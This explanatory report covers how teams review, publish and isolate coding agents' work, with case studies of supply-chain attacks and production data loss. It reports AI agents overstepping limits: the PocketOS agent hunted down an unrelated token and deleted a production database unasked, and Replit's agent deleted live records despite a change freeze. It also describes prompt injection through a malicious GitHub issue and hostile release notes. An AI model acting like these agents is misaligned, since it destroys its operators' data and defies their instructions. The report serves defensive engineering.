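The two studies used different projects and different definitions of a fault, so both results could be right. Agents may introduce no more bugs overall but more of the kind that people notice and fix quickly. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues' comparison within repositories is useful because some projects are more prone to bugs than others. But neither study examined dependency updates separately, and Takerngsaksiri and colleagues deliberately ignored fixes that shared only routine files, such as lockfiles, with the original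 change. A team can reasonably assume that agents' merged changes need at least as much checking as people's.

Agent pull requests may be getting less human review. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues cite Duma and colleagues' finding that 61.4% of them had no recorded human review.

### Permission prompts are a different kind of approval

Many coding agents also ask for approval before they run a command or edit a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the resulting "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of these requests.

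A team shouldn't count permission prompts as an approval gate for merging. Each prompt covers one action the agent hasn't taken yet, and the person answering it is normally the one who started the agent. That person can stop the agent from deleting files or leaking a secret, but can't know whether the finished change will work. A code reviewer judges the finished change, with test results, and should be someone other than the person who started the agent.

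A 97% approval rate doesn't prove carelessness, since most commands are probably safe. An experiment by Anthropic is better evidence. Anthropic had a research vendor recruit 1,053 paid testers for a coding study, and each session included one prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. They refused about 17% of the time early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic's automated classifier blocked 89% of the same commands.

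Anthropic had an interest in this result, because it was about to make the classifier the default. The testers were also working in an artificial environment, where a mistake wouldn't have deleted their own files. Neither fact easily explains the decline over a session, which fits He and colleagues' finding about silent approvals.

Users of Claude Code reject 39% of the plans the agent presents for approval. Some of those rejections must be matters of taste, but people seem to engage more when they can judge a whole proposal. This favours one well-prepared review of an update over dozens of small confirmations.

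### Letting low-risk changes skip review

A team can reserve reviewers' limited attention for the changes that matter most. Vercel did this in a repository that contains its website, documentation, sign-up flow and dashboards, and receives over 400 pull requests a week. Before the change, people approved more than half of pull requests without comment, and the average wait from ready-for-review to merge was 29 hours. Phamous and colleagues report that an agent now merges 58% of pull requests without a human reviewer and the average wait has fallen to 10.9 hours.

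Google's Gemini, a language model, reads each pull request's title, description and changes and labels the risk as high or low. It must first quote evidence from the changed lines. Changes to authentication, payments, data integrity, security or infrastructure are high-risk and need a person's approval. Styling, documentation, tests, refactoring and switched-off features are low-risk, and the agent approves them.

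Regardless of the model's output, any pull request that changes 100 files or more is high-risk, and files listed in `CODEOWNERS` always need human review. The model has no tools, and if it fails or returns an invalid answer, the pull request goes to a person.

Vercel introduced model approval of pull requests in three phases. The model first labelled pull requests without affecting them, then posted its labels for engineers to challenge, and finally began approving pull requests. Vercel decided in advance to stop if reverts rose above three times their usual rate of 1.7%, if rollbacks exceeded 7.2 a week, or if the team came to oppose it.

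Engineers reverted none of the 671 low-risk pull requests that skipped review, and two of the 513 low-risk ones that people reviewed anyway. Phamous and colleagues conclude that skipping review made no measurable difference. This is fair as far as it goes, but the experiment could hardly have detected one:

- Authors chose whether to ask for review, so they may have skipped it when they felt sure of a change.
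- Two reverts are very few. If the true rate were the same in both groups, both reverts would still fall among the reviewed changes about 19% of the time.
- A revert happens only when somebody notices a fault and chooses to undo the change. Engineers may repair a small fault with a new commit instead, and Vercel didn't count those repairs.

The headline figure, that 58% of all pull requests skipped review, is also hard to reconcile with the rest of the account. Authors still got reviews for 43% of low-risk pull requests, so 57% of those skipped review. At that rate, the overall figure could reach about 58% only if every pull request were low-risk, but Vercel counted 261 high-risk ones in one stage of the experiment alone. Authors may have asked for fewer reviews later, or the 58% may refer only to low-risk pull requests.

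The effect on high-risk changes is more encouraging. Each reviewer's load fell from 13 pull requests a week to just over five. For large high-risk changes, the wait for a first review fell from 24.7 hours to 9.0. Reviewers raised security concerns in 27.2% of high-risk pull requests, up from 6.3%, although the model's visible warnings may have prompted some of these. Quick approvals of high-risk changes barely fell, from 12.4% to 11.9%. One rollback during the experiment involved an incident. It followed a change that the model had labelled high-risk and a person had approved.

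A team shouldn't copy this classifier unchanged for dependency updates. Vercel's published categories don't mention such updates, and the model labels a change low-risk if it finds no evidence of risk in the changed lines. In a manifest-only update, those lines contain little more than version numbers and checksums, while the new code is inside the package. Treating changes to tests as low-risk is also unsafe if an agent can weaken a test to make its repair pass.

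Attackers can also target the classifier with hostile text, particularly because Dependabot copies release notes into its pull requests. Vercel says a successful attack would, at worst, get one low-risk pull request approved automatically. That seems too optimistic, because an attacker would try to get a high-risk change labelled as low-risk. The file limit and the `CODEOWNERS` rule would still apply, so they are probably the more important protection.

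### Bulk maintenance at Spotify and the Ministry of Justice

Spotify auto-merges on a far larger scale, but most of its more than 2.5 million maintenance pull requests came from scripts, which a person can check once. Spotify also keeps its services very similar, so a change that works in one is more likely to work in another. An agent may write a different repair each time, so a good result in one component is weaker evidence about the next. Spotify's total shows that auto-merge is practical at this scale, but its safety can't be judged without a rate of reverts or incidents.

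When many repositories need the same update, the UK Ministry of Justice's *How to review Dependabot pull requests* usually allows an engineer to review one pull request closely, then approve and merge the rest with a bulk tool. Major updates are an exception, because the engineer has to check each project to make sure the breaking changes don't affect it.

Reviewing an update once and merging it in bulk saves reviewers time, since the release notes and the package's new code are the same in every repository. But projects use the package differently, and a minor update can contain an unannounced breaking change, so bulk merging still depends on each project's own tests. It also lets one mistaken review affect every repository at once, so a team might merge the update in a few repositories first and wait before merging the rest.

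Under the Ministry's instructions, some checks also cannot pass until an engineer has reviewed the update. When Dependabot opens a pull request, the checks run without access to secrets, so any check that needs a secret fails. The engineer reads the release notes and the code for security problems, then closes and reopens the pull request to run the checks with secrets. This protects the secrets from a malicious package, but the engineer has to look at the test results again before merging.

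### How many faults get through

A simple formula helps to compare reviewing everything with reviewing selectively:

escaped faults = changes × fault rate × (1 − test detection) × (1 − review detection)

In this hypothetical example, a team has 400 changes a week. Of these, 232 are low-risk and 0.5% of them are faulty, while 4% of the other 168 are faulty. Tests catch 60% of faults, and reviewers catch 50% of those that remain.

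Each week, the low-risk changes contain 1.16 faults before any checks, and the others contain 6.72. If people review everything, 7.88 × 0.4 × 0.5 = 1.58 faults escape. If the low-risk changes skip review, 1.81 escape. But if reviewers use the time they save to catch 60% of the faults in the remaining changes, 1.54 escape.

The difference between 1.58 and 1.54 is far too small to settle the question, but the calculation shows that the result depends on how many more faults reviewers catch in the changes they still review. Selective review breaks even when detection in those changes rises from 50% to about 59%. Vercel's results suggest that reviewers may become more attentive, but nobody has measured the share of faults they catch before and after a switch to selective review.

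The assumption that reviewers catch half the faults in low-risk changes is probably optimistic. If they approve most of these changes at a glance and catch only 10% of the faults, reviewing everything lets through 1.76 faults, and skipping review of the low-risk changes adds 0.05.

Classifier errors have the opposite effect. Vercel's model labelled 93% of data-integrity changes as high-risk and missed the other 7%. If 7% of the 168 riskier changes each week skipped review by mistake, or about 12, then 1.65 faults would escape even with the better review, which is worse than reviewing everything. Fixed rules for sensitive files are therefore worth having even when the classifier seems accurate.

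The formula assumes that tests and reviewers miss faults independently, which is unlikely to be quite true. A subtle change in a library's behaviour can pass the tests and also look correct to a reviewer, especially one reassured by the passing tests. If reviewers caught only 30% of the faults that the tests missed, 2.21 faults would escape with universal review. The formula also counts every fault equally, although a misplaced button matters much less than a leaked customer record.

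### Who should approve which update

A team can route dependency updates by what they change. The following scheme is a cautious starting point:

| Change | Who approves | What they need to see |
|---|---|---|
| Manifest-only patch update | Nobody, if a program confirms that only versions changed, the waiting period has passed and the tests run the calls to the package | A record of the versions and test results, for spot checks |
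| Manifest-only minor update | A maintainer, who can approve identical updates in bulk | Changelog, affected calls and test results |
| Major update | An owner of the code that uses the package | Migration guide, affected calls, test results and rollback plan |
| Code repair for any update | A code owner who didn't start the agent | The whole change, affected calls elsewhere, test edits in a separate commit, test results and rollback plan |
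| Change to the pipeline | The people responsible for the pipeline | Changed checks, commands and credentials, a test run without secrets, and a way to restore the old pipeline |

An update that fits more than one row should follow the strictest one. For example, a patch update that needs a code repair goes to a code owner, because the new version was supposed to be compatible but has already broken something.

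A platform's path settings can't enforce all of this. A team could let Copilot approve changes that touch only the manifest and lockfile, but a major update can change the same files as a patch. A separate program has to compare the old and new versions and choose the approval route. If the branch requires an approval, the program also needs permission to approve patch updates, and the team should limit the permission to those updates.

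The table lists the affected calls because a pull request shows only the lines that changed, so a manifest-only update shows none of the code that uses the package. Reviewers of ordinary changes sometimes need to see unchanged code too. In *Reviewing Beyond the Change*, Farrag (2026) examined 92,042 review comments on agents' pull requests and found that 6.5% named existing code outside the change. The true share is probably higher, because the method misses many such references. These references were more common in larger repositories, where a reviewer is also less likely to know every place that uses a package. A program can search for the package's name and attach a list of calls, which takes much less effort than having each reviewer search.

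For code repairs, the number of commits may help a team decide which pull requests to review most closely. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues found that an agent's pull request with ten times as many commits as another in the same repository had 6.1 times the odds of needing a later fix. This is only a correlation, and harder tasks take more commits, but it gives reviewers a reason to read more carefully when an agent has needed many attempts.

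Changes to the pipeline need review before CI runs them, because an altered workflow could expose a secret the first time it runs. GitHub's *Review output from Copilot* tells reviewers to be especially alert to changes in the workflow folder. By default, GitHub doesn't run workflows on Copilot's changes until a person approves the run. A team can turn this protection off to get test results sooner, but should first make sure those workflows can't access secrets.

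## Packaging and publishing a release

A merged update reaches the users of a library or tool only after the project publishes a release. Some of this work is writing, which an agent can draft and a person can correct. The rest is mechanical, and its result should depend only on the approved code.

### Dividing the work

| Step | What an agent can do | Who or what completes it |
|---|---|---|
| Gather the changes | Group and summarise them | A script lists every pull request merged since the last release |
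| Choose the version number | Propose one and give reasons | A maintainer, after an automatic check |
| Write the release notes | Draft them | A maintainer |
| Build the package | Nothing | A fixed CI job, from an approved commit |
| Sign it | Nothing | The build platform |
| Publish it | Nothing | A fixed CI job, with a maintainer's approval |
| Announce it | Draft the message | A fixed job, once the package is available |

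Hardly anyone would notice an extra file in a built package, even if they could spot a mistake in the release notes. The build job should therefore start in a clean environment from a commit that people have approved, never from the agent's working folder.

The JavaScript library nuqs, which has over three million downloads a week, divides its releases along these lines, though without an agent. Best (2026), in *Staged publishing for supply-chain security*, describes three phases:

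1. **Draft.** A maintainer starts a workflow that works out the version number, runs the tests, uploads the package to a holding area on npm and opens a draft of the release notes on GitHub.
2. **Validate.** A maintainer checks the package and approves it.
3. **Finalise.** The maintainer publishes the notes, which also creates a Git tag, a label marking the released commit. Another workflow confirms that the package is live and then notifies the people whose issues it resolves.

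Before approval, the maintainer can discard the package and draft notes and start again, so an agent could safely rewrite the notes at this stage.

Release notes still need a careful reader, because agents in other projects will use them to decide what to repair. A script can at least check that the draft mentions every merged pull request.

### From 2.4.0 to 3.0.0

Suppose a JavaScript library for formatting dates is at version 2.3.1, and its maintainers have since merged three pull requests:

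- `fix: correct week numbers`
- `feat: add formatRange`
- `chore: update time-zone package`

nuqs calculates its version numbers from labels like these. A `fix` raises the patch number, a `feat` raises the minor number, a `chore` raises nothing, and an exclamation mark after any label signals a breaking change and raises the major number. Under these rules the next version is 2.4.0, and an agent that read only the titles would propose the same.

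But in the third pull request, a coding agent had also deleted a function called `formatShort`, because nothing in the library used it any more. The reviewer compares the library's functions with those in 2.3.1 and notices that `formatShort` is missing. Any program that calls it will break, so the release has to become 3.0.0.

JavaScript manifests often specify a dependency's version in a form like `^2.3.1`, which accepts 2.4.0 but not 3.0.0. If the release had been numbered 2.4.0, it would have reached many users automatically and broken some of their programs.

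An automatic check could have caught this by comparing the names that each version exports:

- 2.3.1 exports `format`, `formatShort` and `parse`.
- The new build exports `format`, `formatRange` and `parse`.

If any old name is missing, the check requires a major version. The agent may propose a larger version increase than the check requires, but not a smaller one. Tools such as cargo-semver-checks for Rust and japicmp for Java are more thorough and also detect changes to a function's parameters.

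Running the tests from 2.3.1 against the new build would have exposed the problem. The library's current tests might not have, since an agent that deletes a function usually deletes its tests too. The old tests might also reveal a function that still exists but behaves differently, which comparing function names can't do.

If nobody meant to remove `formatShort`, the maintainers could restore it and publish 2.4.0 after all. That is often better for users, because some update bots skip major versions by default, and a major release would leave some users without the week-number fix.

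### Why publishing needs a stricter gate than merging

A team can revert a bad merge before anyone outside the project has used it, but strangers can install a published package almost at once. Since July 2026, npm has scanned new packages for malware before anyone can install them, which typically takes about five minutes, according to GitHub's *npm publish-time malware scanning and dual-use metadata* (2026).

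The scan doesn't catch everything. In October 2026, an attacker published a malicious version of the development kit for Tensorlake, a platform for running AI agents. Mishcon de Reya's *Shai-Hulud Burrows Into The Software Supply Chain* (2026) reports that researchers detected it about 11 minutes after publication. At its usual 12,000 downloads a week, the package would have been downloaded about 13 times in those 11 minutes, counting all versions. A package with 12.7 million downloads a week, such as TanStack's React router, would be downloaded nearly 14,000 times in the same period. Many of those downloads would be of older versions pinned in lockfiles, but the number at risk could still be large.

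Some ecosystems have no separate upload step to guard. For example, a new version of a Go module is a tag in its repository. Help Net Security's *Check your GitHub repos* (2026) describes a campaign in November in which an attacker with stolen GitHub credentials pushed malicious code into tens of thousands of repositories. Automatic publishing then included the code in releases of a PHP package and a Go module, though in the Go releases it was in a workflow file that Go builds never run. A project that publishes this way should restrict who can create version tags and deny its agent that permission.

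### What a publisher can withdraw

Registries offer several ways to withdraw a release, and none of them reaches the copies people have already installed.

| Action | Effect on new installs | What stays in place |
|---|---|---|
| Unpublish (npm) | The version is no longer available from npm | Copies in caches, mirrors and existing installations |
| Deprecate (npm) | The installation goes ahead with a warning | The whole package |
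| Yank (PyPI) | Installers skip the version unless a project pins it exactly | The files, which remain downloadable |
| Retract (Go) | Go's tools no longer choose the version as the latest, and warn those who use it | The version, which existing projects can still build with |

Under npm's policy, a publisher can unpublish a version within 72 hours if no other package in the registry depends on it. After that, the package must also have a single owner and fewer than 300 downloads in the past week. The publisher can never reuse the version number, so the repaired package needs a new one. To retract a version in Go, a maintainer must publish a newer one, because the retraction is a line in the newer version's manifest.

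These rules protect users from a publisher who removes a package they rely on, but they make popular packages the hardest to clean up. In May 2026, attackers published 84 malicious versions of 42 packages from TanStack, a group of JavaScript libraries. According to OSV's advisory *GHSA-g7cv-rxg3-hmpx* (2026), TanStack's maintainers could only deprecate the versions that other people's packages depended on, and had to ask npm's security team to remove the files.

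Yanking or retracting is appropriate for a release that is merely broken. If a release is malicious, its publisher should ask the registry to remove it, because projects whose manifest or lockfile already names that release may keep installing it after it is yanked or retracted.

### A stolen publishing token at Cline

Cline is a coding agent with a command-line version packaged for npm. *Post-mortem* (Rizwan, 2026) is the project's own account of how someone published an unauthorised version.

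In December 2025, the project set up an AI agent to sort incoming issues. The agent read issues that anyone on GitHub could open, and it could run shell commands. It could read the repository and write to issues but couldn't change code. However, its workflow shared a cache (stored files that speed up later runs) with the nightly release workflow, which held the publishing secrets. An attacker could use a malicious issue to control the agent, plant files in the cache, and wait for the release workflow to load them.

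Adnan Khan, a security researcher, reported this on 1 January 2026. The team didn't act until he published his findings on 9 February. It then removed the vulnerable workflows within 30 minutes and began replacing its credentials, but it deleted the wrong npm token. The exposed token still worked, even though the management page the team checked showed no active tokens.

Eight days later, somebody used that token to publish Cline 2.3.0. The only change besides the version number was an instruction to install OpenClaw, another open-source project. The release stayed up for about eight hours. Rizwan describes the impact as low because OpenClaw isn't malicious, but whoever held the token could have published malicious code instead.

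The issue-sorting agent had roughly the permissions a cautious team would choose, apart from its shell access. Those limits didn't protect the release because the release job used files that the agent's job could write, without verifying them. Read-only access to the repository is therefore not enough if the two jobs share a cache.

Cline has since removed the issue-sorting agent, stopped using caches in workflows that handle publishing credentials, and replaced its stored npm tokens with trusted publishing.

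### Trusted publishing

With trusted publishing, a CI job proves its identity to the registry each time it publishes, so the project doesn't have to store a token. PyPI and RubyGems offer it too. On npm, with GitHub as the CI service, it works like this:

1. In the package's settings, a maintainer names the repository and workflow file that may publish it. The maintainer can also require a particular GitHub environment, which may have its own reviewers.
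2. The release workflow starts, and its job has permission to request an identity token.
3. GitHub gives the job a signed token that identifies the repository and workflow.
4. npm verifies the signature and compares these details with the maintainer's settings.
5. If they match, npm exchanges the identity token for a publishing credential that expires within minutes.
6. The job uses this credential to upload the package.

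An agent that searches the repository's secrets will find no npm token. Its own workflow can't get one either, because its filename doesn't match. npm also requires two-factor authentication to change these settings, so an automated job can't simply add itself to the list. (Two-factor authentication means a second proof of identity, such as a security key or a code from a phone.)

Old tokens keep working until the team revokes them or turns on npm's setting to disallow tokens. That setting would have blocked Cline's forgotten token.

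An agent may still be able to start the release workflow. The sample workflow in npm's documentation runs whenever someone pushes a tag beginning with "v", so an agent that can create tags could publish a release without seeing a credential.

The same sample installs the dependencies, builds the package, runs the tests and publishes in one job that has permission to request an identity token. As with the job that writes to a repository, it is safer to keep the dependencies' code out of the publishing job by building and testing the package in an earlier job.

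npm's documentation claims that the short-lived tokens "cannot be extracted or reused", but the TanStack attackers did extract one. According to the advisory, they planted malicious files in the cache, and their code then read the identity token from the memory of the machine running the release workflow. They never changed the workflow itself. Trusted publishing alone would probably not have protected Cline from a determined attacker either, since Cline had the same weakness in its cache. Its decision to stop using caches in release workflows is at least as important as the change of credentials. GitHub has since made the shared cache read-only for workflows with less trusted triggers.

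Another flaw was that npm checked a repository's name but not its permanent GitHub ID, so if a maintainer had renamed or deleted a repository, somebody else could register the old name and publish the package. Help Net Security's *npm Trusted Publishing flaw exposed 1,500+ npm packages to takeover* (2026) reports that Bloom Security found more than 1,500 packages exposed this way. Nobody knows whether an attacker used the flaw. Since October 2026, a configuration's first successful publication has tied it to the permanent ID. GitHub hasn't confirmed that this also covers configurations already in use, so maintainers who have renamed a repository may want to check their settings.

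### Human approval on npm

npm added an approval gate of its own in May 2026. Under staged publishing, the CI job uploads the package to a holding area, and nobody can install it until a maintainer approves it with two-factor authentication. npm describes this as "proof-of-presence", which automated publishing normally lacks. It is a staged write, like those that limit an agent's changes to a repository, except that the final step belongs to a person.

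The maintainer can download and inspect the staged package, then approve or reject it on the website or from the command line. The short-lived credential from trusted publishing can upload a package but can't approve one. GitHub's *Staged publishing and new install-time controls for npm* (2026) recommends approving from a trusted device. A maintainer who uses coding agents should probably choose a device that no agent can operate.

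Best found that a staged package can wait indefinitely, and that a rejected package's version number can be reused. So in the date-library example, a reviewer who noticed the missing function at this stage could still restore it and release a correct 2.4.0.

Since September 2026, new trusted-publishing configurations allow only staging unless the maintainer also permits direct publishing. GitHub's *Multiple trusted publishing configurations for npm* (2026) adds that the approval button stays disabled until the malware scan finishes. Older projects need to check their settings, because npm left configurations from before 20 May 2026 able to publish directly. A package can have up to ten configurations and a job needs to match only one, so a single old configuration that permits direct publishing lets a matching job publish without approval.

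GitHub argues that staging stops a compromised pipeline from spreading malware. This is convincing when an attacker stages an unplanned release, because the maintainer receives an email about a version they didn't start. It is less convincing when the malicious code is in a release the maintainer expected, because they may approve it after a glance at the version number, as reviewers often do with pull requests.

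npm is also introducing batch approval, in which one two-factor check can release up to 100 packages. This will save time for projects with many packages, but all 42 of TanStack's affected packages would have fitted into one batch.

### What a provenance attestation proves

When GitHub Actions or GitLab publishes a public package from a public repository through trusted publishing, npm automatically attaches a provenance attestation. This is a signed record of where and how the package was built, including the repository, the commit and the workflow run.

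SLSA's *Build*, part of version 1.2 of the framework, grades such records by how hard they are to forge:

| Build level | Requirement | Protection |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | None |
| 1 | A record of how the package was built, which may be unsigned | Against mistakes, such as building from the wrong commit |
| 2 | A hosted build platform creates and signs the record | Against tampering after the build |
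| 3 | The platform also isolates builds from each other and keeps the signing key away from the build steps | Against tampering during the build |

An npm user can run `npm audit signatures` to verify the signatures on the packages in a project. The user, or a program with a list of expected sources, then has to compare the repository named in each attestation with the package's real repository. This comparison matters because an attacker who exploited the repository-name flaw would have received a valid attestation for the attacker's own repository.

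A correct repository and a valid signature don't show that the code is safe. The TanStack attackers published through the project's real release pipeline, and Snyk's *TanStack npm packages compromised* (2026) calls the result the first documented malicious npm package with valid SLSA provenance. Then in August, an attacker published ten malicious versions of OpenAPI React Query Codegen, all with valid provenance, according to Socket's *OpenAPI React Query Codegen Compromised in Mini Shai-Hulud npm Supply Chain Attack* (2026).

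Level 3 requires the platform to stop one run from influencing another. This is meant to prevent attacks like the one on TanStack, in which a poisoned cache allowed such influence. But no build level requires a check of the source code itself. If an agent adds a vulnerability and a reviewer approves it, a Level 3 platform will still build and sign the vulnerable version.

nuqs uses an additional check that doesn't rely on GitHub's build machines. The maintainer rebuilds the package on another computer from the same commit, then compares its hash (a short fingerprint of the contents) with the hash npm reports. A match shows that the package contains what that commit produces and nothing else. This would probably have exposed the TanStack releases, because the attackers had added a 2.3 MB file to packages whose source code didn't contain it.

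The comparison works only if the build is reproducible, meaning that the same source always gives an identical package. nuqs achieves this by fixing the versions of its build tools and rebuilding in a matching environment. A project whose builds embed the current time, for example, would have to remove the timestamp first. Once this is set up, a program can run the comparison for every staged release, so the maintainer has more evidence than a version number before approving it.

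## Keeping production systems and client data out of the agent's reach

A web service's production system, the one its customers use, holds their records, and a single command can delete those records. Approval rules for merging and publishing code don't prevent this, because an agent with the right credential can send the command directly to the production system.

An update agent can end up in the same position as in the incidents described below, though none of them was a dependency update. For example, a new version of a database library may require changes to the tables, and the agent has to try them out somewhere.

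### Nine seconds at PocketOS

PocketOS makes software that car-rental businesses use to manage bookings, payments and customer records. It kept its data with Railway, a cloud hosting company. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* dates the deletion to 24 April 2026. Jer Crane, the founder of PocketOS, described it soon afterwards in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*:

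1. A coding agent (Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6) was doing a routine task in staging, a copy of the system for testing, when it ran into a credential mismatch.
2. It tried to fix the mismatch by deleting a Railway volume, the storage that holds a database. Nobody had asked it to delete anything.
3. It looked for an access token and found one in a file unrelated to the task. PocketOS had created this token to add and remove web domains.
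4. It sent Railway one request, `volumeDelete`. The token turned out to be valid for deletions too, and the volume was the production one. Railway's system asked for no confirmation.
5. The volume's backups disappeared with it. The whole deletion took nine seconds.

The newest backup PocketOS could restore was three months old. The next day, a Saturday, people arrived to collect cars from rental businesses that no longer had their bookings. Crane spent the day helping those businesses rebuild the bookings from payment histories, calendars and emails.

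Railway's reply, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* by Mahmoud Abdelwahab, confirms the token and the request. It adds that Railway has recovered the database and PocketOS has all its data back.

Press reports differ on the agent's task and on how much data was recovered. Business Today's *It took 9 seconds* (2026) describes the task as "routine infrastructure optimisation" and reports that the agent misread a command to "clean up unused resources". Neither detail appears in Crane's post, which is the better source. HotHardware's *Claude AI Agent Confesses to Wiping a Company's Entire Database* estimates that PocketOS lost three months of data, and Techzine's *AI agent deleted production environment after acting autonomously* reports that the company could not fully recover the last few months. Both match the situation when Crane first wrote. Tom's Hardware's *Victim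 of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026) later reported that Railway had restored the data "apparently in full", and quoted a message from Crane on 27 April confirming the recovery. A full recovery seems likely, although none of these accounts gives the number of records restored.

Several controls could have interrupted the sequence:

| Step | Control that would have stopped it |
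|---|---|
| The credential fails in staging | A job that ends and reports the error |
| The agent searches for another token | A container that holds only the project's code, with no production secrets |
| The agent contacts Railway | A firewall that blocks Railway's API |
| Railway accepts a domain token for a deletion | A token that can change only domain settings |
| Railway deletes the volume at once | A delay, and approval by a second person |
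| The backups disappear too | Copies under an account that the token can't reach |

Separate accounts for staging and production would probably not have been enough. The token was for managing domains for PocketOS's services, so it might well have belonged to the production account. The company also needed to keep the token off the machine where the agent was working.

Crane complains that every Railway token is effectively all-powerful. Abdelwahab replies that Railway also offers tokens for a single workspace, project or environment, but admits that its set-up process didn't make the right choice obvious. These narrower tokens limit where a program can act, but Abdelwahab mentions finer permissions only for outside apps that sign in through Railway, so a token for the production project might still have been able to delete its database.

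When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent listed the safety rules it had broken. The list is weak evidence of what caused the deletion, because a model writes such an explanation afterwards, based on the conversation so far. The incident is much better evidence that such rules can fail. According to Crane, both Cursor's built-in instructions and PocketOS's own project rules prohibited this kind of action, and neither prevented it.

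### Three more cases

In July 2025, a coding agent from Replit, an online development platform, deleted a live database with records on 1,206 executives and nearly 1,200 companies. Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community for software businesses, was using the agent to build an app. SaaStr reports that he had declared a freeze on all changes and repeated it eleven times in capital letters. But the app used one database for both development and production, so the agent could change live records while supposedly working on a test version.

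Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed that the agent "in development deleted data from the production database" and called this unacceptable (Fortune, 2025). Replit then began giving each app separate development and production databases and limiting the agent to the development one by default. It also announced a mode in which the agent can only plan. SaaStr doubts that this would enforce a freeze. A freeze would be more reliable if the platform withdrew the agent's write credential until a person restored it.

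In the second case, the developer granted the access deliberately. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1676* (2026) dates the case to 28 July 2026. Antipov's Russian-language report, *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я»* (2026), says the developer connected Claude Opus 5 directly to a website's live database at Supabase, a hosting provider, and let it run commands and fix problems on its own.

The agent used Prisma, a tool that changes a database's structure through small scripts called migrations. *Don't Let Your AI Agent Delete Your Production Database* (Madden, 2026) explains that older versions of Prisma plan a new migration by replaying all the earlier ones in a disposable "shadow" database, which they first empty without requiring confirmation. The agent gave the live database's address as that of the shadow database, so Prisma emptied the live database and began to rebuild its tables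 from an outdated set of migrations.

All 22 tables lost their contents, including users, reviews and almost 130 entries about software tools. Two tables disappeared entirely because the old migrations didn't include them. It was a personal project, and the developer recovered or rebuilt most of the content. This account comes from the developer's own posts. Madden, who writes for Prisma, confirms that the tool works this way but relies on those posts for the event.

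The command was `prisma migrate diff`, which sounds like a harmless comparison. A rule requiring approval for commands that contain "delete" or "drop" would have let it through.

Amazon disputes the third case. In February 2026, the Financial Times reported that an Amazon Web Services (AWS) system had been down for 13 hours in December 2025. According to GeekWire's summary of the report, four people familiar with the matter said that engineers had let Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, make changes, and that it chose to "delete and recreate the environment". An AWS spokesperson confirmed to Reuters that an outage had affected a cost-management feature.

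Amazon blames user error, "specifically misconfigured access controls", and argues that any developer tool or manual action could have caused the same problem. The outage affected one service in one of its 39 regions, and Amazon received no customer inquiries about it. Amazon also calls the newspaper's claim of a second AWS incident "entirely false". A spokesperson later told GeekWire that the second event had happened elsewhere in Amazon.

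Both accounts of the December outage involve the engineer's permissions. Amazon told The Stack that the engineer's role, the set of permissions attached to the account, was broader than expected. According to The Decoder, the Financial Times reported that Kiro had the same permissions as its operator and that the engineers didn't need a second person's approval. Amazon has since made peer review mandatory for production access. People can reasonably disagree about whether this was an AI failure, but limiting the role would have helped either way.

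| | What gave the agent access | Which safeguard failed | What was lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| PocketOS | A token in an unrelated file | Written rules for the agent | Bookings and customer records, until Railway recovered them |
| Replit and SaaStr | One database for development and production | A freeze announced in the chat | Live records, later recovered |
| July 2026 | A direct connection from the developer | None reported | 22 tables, mostly recovered or rebuilt |
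| Kiro at AWS | An engineer's broad role | Kiro's default request for permission, if it was on | One service for 13 hours, according to the Financial Times |

In these four cases, agents got access to production systems in different ways, so a team that closes only one route may leave the others open. Because the cases are few and well publicised, they can't be used to estimate how often agents damage production systems.

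### Giving each job its own access

Suppose a company that stores rental bookings has to update its database library, and the new version needs an extra column in one table. The work can go to separate jobs:

| Job | What its credential allows | What it can't do |
|---|---|---|
| Repair and test the code | Use a temporary database that contains invented bookings | Connect to staging or production |
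| Test in staging | Install this build in the staging account | Read or change anything in production |
| Change the live table | Apply one approved migration | Run other database commands |
| Deploy | Replace the running version with this build | Read records, or delete storage |
| Back up | Add a new copy to a separate account | Alter or delete earlier copies |

The agent does only the first job, and fixed programs do the rest. Each program uses a short-lived credential that the platform issues when the job starts. An agent that misreads its task can then ruin a temporary database, which the next run will replace.

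Development, staging and production should be separate accounts with the cloud provider. Labels such as "staging" help people, but they don't stop a credential that works in both staging and production. Fortune (2026) describes how an engineer, Alexey Grigorev, made a small set-up mistake on a new laptop. Claude Code then mistook his live website for duplicates that were safe to remove, and erased the site and a database with years of course data. If the laptop had held credentials only for a development account, the same confusion would not have harmed the live site.

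Each credential should also limit which actions the agent can take. Permission to deploy shouldn't include permission to delete storage, even in the same account. An agent shouldn't inherit the permissions of the developer who starts it, as Kiro reportedly did. An agent updating a library doesn't need the broad access that a senior engineer may need in an emergency.

Production secrets are often stored where people don't realize an agent can read them. Wisp's *How to Forensically Investigate a Database Wipe* describes an agent that picked up the address and password of a live database from a `.env` file, a common place for a project's local settings. The company had restricted its CI pipeline to two safe Prisma commands, but the agent ran outside the pipeline, in a folder that contained the file, so the restriction didn't apply.

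A team can search its repositories and developers' machines for such secrets, but a search will miss some. It is safer to start the agent in a container that holds the project's code and nothing from the developer's own folders. If someone has committed a secret to the repository, the team has to cancel it and issue a new one, because Git keeps the file in the project's history even after someone deletes it. The team can also set the production database to accept connections only from the production network, so that a leaked password won't work from a laptop.

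Teams still need to keep production systems and client data out of an agent's reach, even if their hosting company offers safer tools. Railway offers agents a connection that uses short-lived tokens and a fixed set of tools, and Abdelwahab claims that these make it impossible for an agent to go rogue. That can be true only for requests that go through the connection. The agent at PocketOS used a stored token to call an older interface directly.

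An agent sometimes needs information from production, for instance to find out whether an update has made a page slower. A narrow reporting service is a better way to provide it than a read-only database login, which would prevent the agent from changing or deleting records but still let it read every customer's record. The service could answer a few fixed queries, such as the running version or the number of errors in the past hour, return totals instead of records, and log each request.

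The main objection to this separation is the effort it takes. Madden admits that many developers give agents production credentials because it is convenient, especially on small projects. For a small team fixing live problems all day, the separation can be a real nuisance. It takes much less effort for dependency updates, since an agent can change an import or a test without seeing the production system.

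### Slowing down deletion and isolating backups

Before the PocketOS incident, Railway waited 48 hours to carry out a volume deletion requested on its website, and the person could undo it during that time, but a deletion requested through the API took effect immediately. Railway has since extended the delay to API requests.

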